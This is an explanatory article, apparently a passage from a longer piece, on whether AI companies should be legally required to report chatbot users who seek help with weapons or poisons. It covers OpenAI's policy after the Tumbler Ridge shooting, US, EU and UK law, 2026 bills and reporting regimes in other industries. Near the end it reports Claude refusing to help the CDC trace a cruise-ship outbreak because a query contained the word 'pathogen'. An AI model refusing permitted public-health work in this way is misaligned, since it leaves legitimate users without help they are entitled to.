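OpenAI replied that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release and can disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It said it tells the police when it identifies an "imminent and credible risk of harm".

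The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports that people who knew of similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok could not say whether the users wanted weapons or were testing the chatbots. That uncertainty is the best defence of OpenAI's silence, but it doesn't justify it in every case. One user received instructions for a poison and then mentioned killing their own parents. OpenAI had no way to find out whether this was a tasteless joke, but the police could have.

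### How OpenAI changed its rule on calling the police

A shooting had already led OpenAI to change its rule by the time the Journal published. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the killer's conversations several times in June 2025. Employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided the case fell below their threshold for reporting and only banned the account.

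On 26 February OpenAI said it had since changed its policies and would now have reported those messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). It is unclear whether the new rule would also have caught the poison queries. Pearl dates them to summer 2025, before the change, while Mediafax places a series of disturbing exchanges at the start of 2026.

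OpenAI then announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many referrals concerned chemicals or bombs. The company also gave no earlier figure for comparison, but it plans regular reports from early 2027, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026).

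In the same announcement, OpenAI said ChatGPT will give fewer details about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will also answer more cautiously if recent chats contain warning signs of violence, and OpenAI is working on applying those stricter limits to anyone it believes is under 18.

Other companies may use a different threshold for reporting. Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, noted that every AI company sets its own policy on when to inform the police (The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026)).

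### American law leaves the decision to the company

No federal statute requires an AI developer to report a user who asks for help with a weapon. The closest general offence, misprision of felony, applies to someone who knows that another person has committed a federal felony and takes steps to conceal it. A question to a chatbot is often not a felony, and a company that bans the user and says nothing has probably not met the courts' standard for concealment. A few states, including Ohio, punish people who knowingly fail to report a felony, but only if the felony has happened or is under way.

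Federal privacy law allows, but does not require, communications providers to disclose the contents of messages to the authorities in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. It is unsettled whether that law covers chatbots.

The AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois require reports of certain incidents, but dangerous questions are not among them. Other state laws cover "companion" chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. Twelve states passed such laws in the first half of 2026, and all of them require companies to respond to users who talk of suicide, usually by directing them to a crisis line. Only Connecticut and Rhode Island extend this to users who talk of harming others or of imminent violence, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Directing someone to a crisis line is not a report to the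 police, and most of these laws exempt research and productivity tools.

A duty could also come from the courts. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff* that a therapist with good reason to believe a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Most states now have some version of this rule (Cobb County Courier, *Should AIs be required to report a human user contemplating violence?*). Families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting want a similar duty to apply to the company. On 18 November OpenAI told a federal court in California that it should not be held to a psychotherapist's standard (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

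OpenAI has a point, since a therapist examines the patient and is trained to judge danger. But the duty in *Tarasoff* depends on a relationship and an identifiable victim, and a user who names their parents as targets meets at least the second condition.

### European and British duties come closer

The EU's AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents involving their models, but not to report suspicious users. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is more relevant. Under Article 18, a hosting service must promptly inform the authorities of the member state concerned if it becomes aware of information suggesting that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has been committed or is likely to be committed.

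A hosting service stores information that users provide and ask it to store. A chatbot that saves conversations fits that definition, but the legislators were thinking mainly of social networks and file storage, and EU courts do not appear to have decided whether chatbots count. If they do, and if any of the users in the Journal's report who seemed to be planning a killing were in the EU, OpenAI may have had a legal duty to report them.

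Some member states also place a duty on individuals. Under section 138 of Germany's criminal code, anyone who credibly learns of a planned murder or bombing in time to prevent it must tell the authorities or the intended victim.

In the United Kingdom, section 38B of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to withhold information that one knows or believes might help prevent an act of terrorism. A safety analyst in London who believed that a user was planning a dirty bomb attack would therefore have to tell the police as soon as reasonably practicable, whatever the employer's policy. The section probably does not apply to an analyst in San Francisco. It also would not require reporting a user who wanted to poison relatives for an inheritance, because terrorism requires a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

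### The bills of 2026

The American bill that comes closest to a reporting duty is the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477), which Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on 25 June 2026. The Commerce Department would decide which models and developers it covers. If a developer learned that a covered model could give people serious help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, it would have to report this to the department within seven days, or sooner if the danger were imminent. The bill includes explosives, which the state AI laws leave out.

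The bill targets what models can do, so a user's question would not by itself trigger a report. But a report would have to include "any known or suspected threat actor", which could be a user, and Commerce could pass it to the police. Developers would also have to report near misses, where serious harm was likely and only luck, such as a user's lack of skill, prevented it. This might cover a case in which a model gave good instructions for a mass poisoning to someone who could not follow them. Fines could reach $2 million for each day of a violation, but the government could use a report as evidence against the developer that filed it only to enforce the bill.

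In July, LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) listed the bill as referred to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, with no amendments. In mid-September, the United States still had no general system for reporting dangerous AI behaviour, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*

Other proposals deal less directly with reporting dangerous queries. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Moran and the Democrat Ted Lieu announced in July, would require incident reports and let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). H.R. 9333 would set up a voluntary programme for reporting flaws in AI systems. OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules that include incident reporting, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety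 rules before it adjourns* (2026).

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants companies to pay heavy fines and compensate victims when their chatbots contribute to a crime. He also says companies should alert the police so that officers can assess the threat themselves. Nobody had drafted his bill by September (WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026)). Even Canada, where the shooting happened, left a reporting duty out of the online safety bill it introduced in June, although British Columbia had asked for one (Fraser Valley Today's *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)).

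### Three reporting duties in other industries

Legislators who wanted a duty to report users would have models to copy.

| | Explosives precursors, EU | Suspicious transactions, US banks | Child sexual abuse material, US platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable grounds to suspect a buyer of certain chemicals | Reason to suspect crime in transactions of, generally, $5,000 or more | Actual knowledge of apparent abuse material |
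| Deadline | 24 hours | 30 days, or 60 if the bank has no suspect | As soon as reasonably possible |
| Recipient | National contact point | Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury | National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to police |

The precursor rule has the most suitable deadline and recipient. An attacker may act within days, so a 30-day deadline would be too long, and a national contact point can employ people who know which chemicals matter. The rule's trigger for reporting is harder to apply to chatbots. A seller watches a short list of products and can notice a customer who cannot explain a purchase, but chatbot users ask about all kinds of chemicals and don't have to explain why. The warning signs that the OPCW's working group proposed could help, although nobody has yet shown that such signs distinguish people planning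 attacks from students.

Banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, partly because banking law sets a low threshold for reporting and regulators can punish a missing report but rarely punish a needless one. The useful part of this system is that it protects banks from lawsuits by the customers they report. AI companies would need the same protection if a law required them to report people who might turn out to be innocent.

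AI companies are most familiar with the child protection rule, which they already follow. OpenAI sent the national center about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025. Abuse material is illegal in itself, and software can recognise known images by comparing them with a database, whereas a question about a toxic chemical is usually legal and its meaning depends on why the person asked.

The American rule does not require platforms to search for the material, and that limit is worth copying. If a statute forced companies to scan conversations, judges might treat the scanning as a government search that needs a warrant, and prosecutors could lose the evidence. A duty that begins when an employee has read a conversation and believes the user plans serious violence avoids most of this problem. But a company could escape that duty by employing fewer people to read flagged conversations, so the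 duty would work only with a separate requirement to review serious flags.

### False alarms, privacy and models without safeguards

ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. A filter that wrongly flagged one message in a million would produce 2,500 false alarms a day, or about 230,000 a quarter. That is over a thousand times the number of referrals OpenAI says it made. No police force could investigate that many, so any workable duty has to leave most of the sorting to company staff. Laidlaw, who thinks a reporting rule should be considered, calls reporting every suspicion "just not workable".

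Filters also wrongly flag people who have good reason to ask. Claude refused to help the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention trace an outbreak on a cruise ship because the questions contained the word "pathogen", according to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026). A police report triggered by the same filter would be much worse than a refusal, which wastes a scientist's time.

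*Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that a legal duty would push companies to report ambiguous remarks they cannot interpret. In Tumbler Ridge, the police knew about the shooter's mental-health crises and the guns in the home, while OpenAI had only the chats. This is a good argument against letting companies judge who is dangerous, but a weaker one against reporting. If OpenAI had reported the chats before the shooting, the police could have considered them alongside what they knew about the guns.

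Privacy groups object to the state learning what people tell a chatbot. EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* (2026), a model law from an American privacy organisation, would stop companies from giving the police access to chats without a proper warrant. The Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms (2026), a Canadian civil-liberties group, also wants warrant-based safeguards. People confide in chatbots about anger and despair, and some would stop if they feared a visit from the police. But the police cannot apply for a warrant if the only evidence is a conversation they have never heard of. A narrow duty could address most of the privacy concern by having companies send the police a short account of the threat and the user's identity, and requiring a warrant for the rest of the chat history.

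The remaining worry is that a reporting law would push careful plotters to open models, which they can run on their own computers without safeguards. Pearl guesses that an uncensored equivalent of today's most alarming models might be about two years away. Some plotters would certainly switch, but many attackers are not careful, and OpenAI's users kept asking about poisons even though the company could read every word. OpenAI also says publicly that it refers people to the police, so a law would give plotters only a little more reason to leave.

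A reporting duty would have no effect on people who did switch, and the first person able to notice a plot might then be the shop assistant who sells the ingredients.
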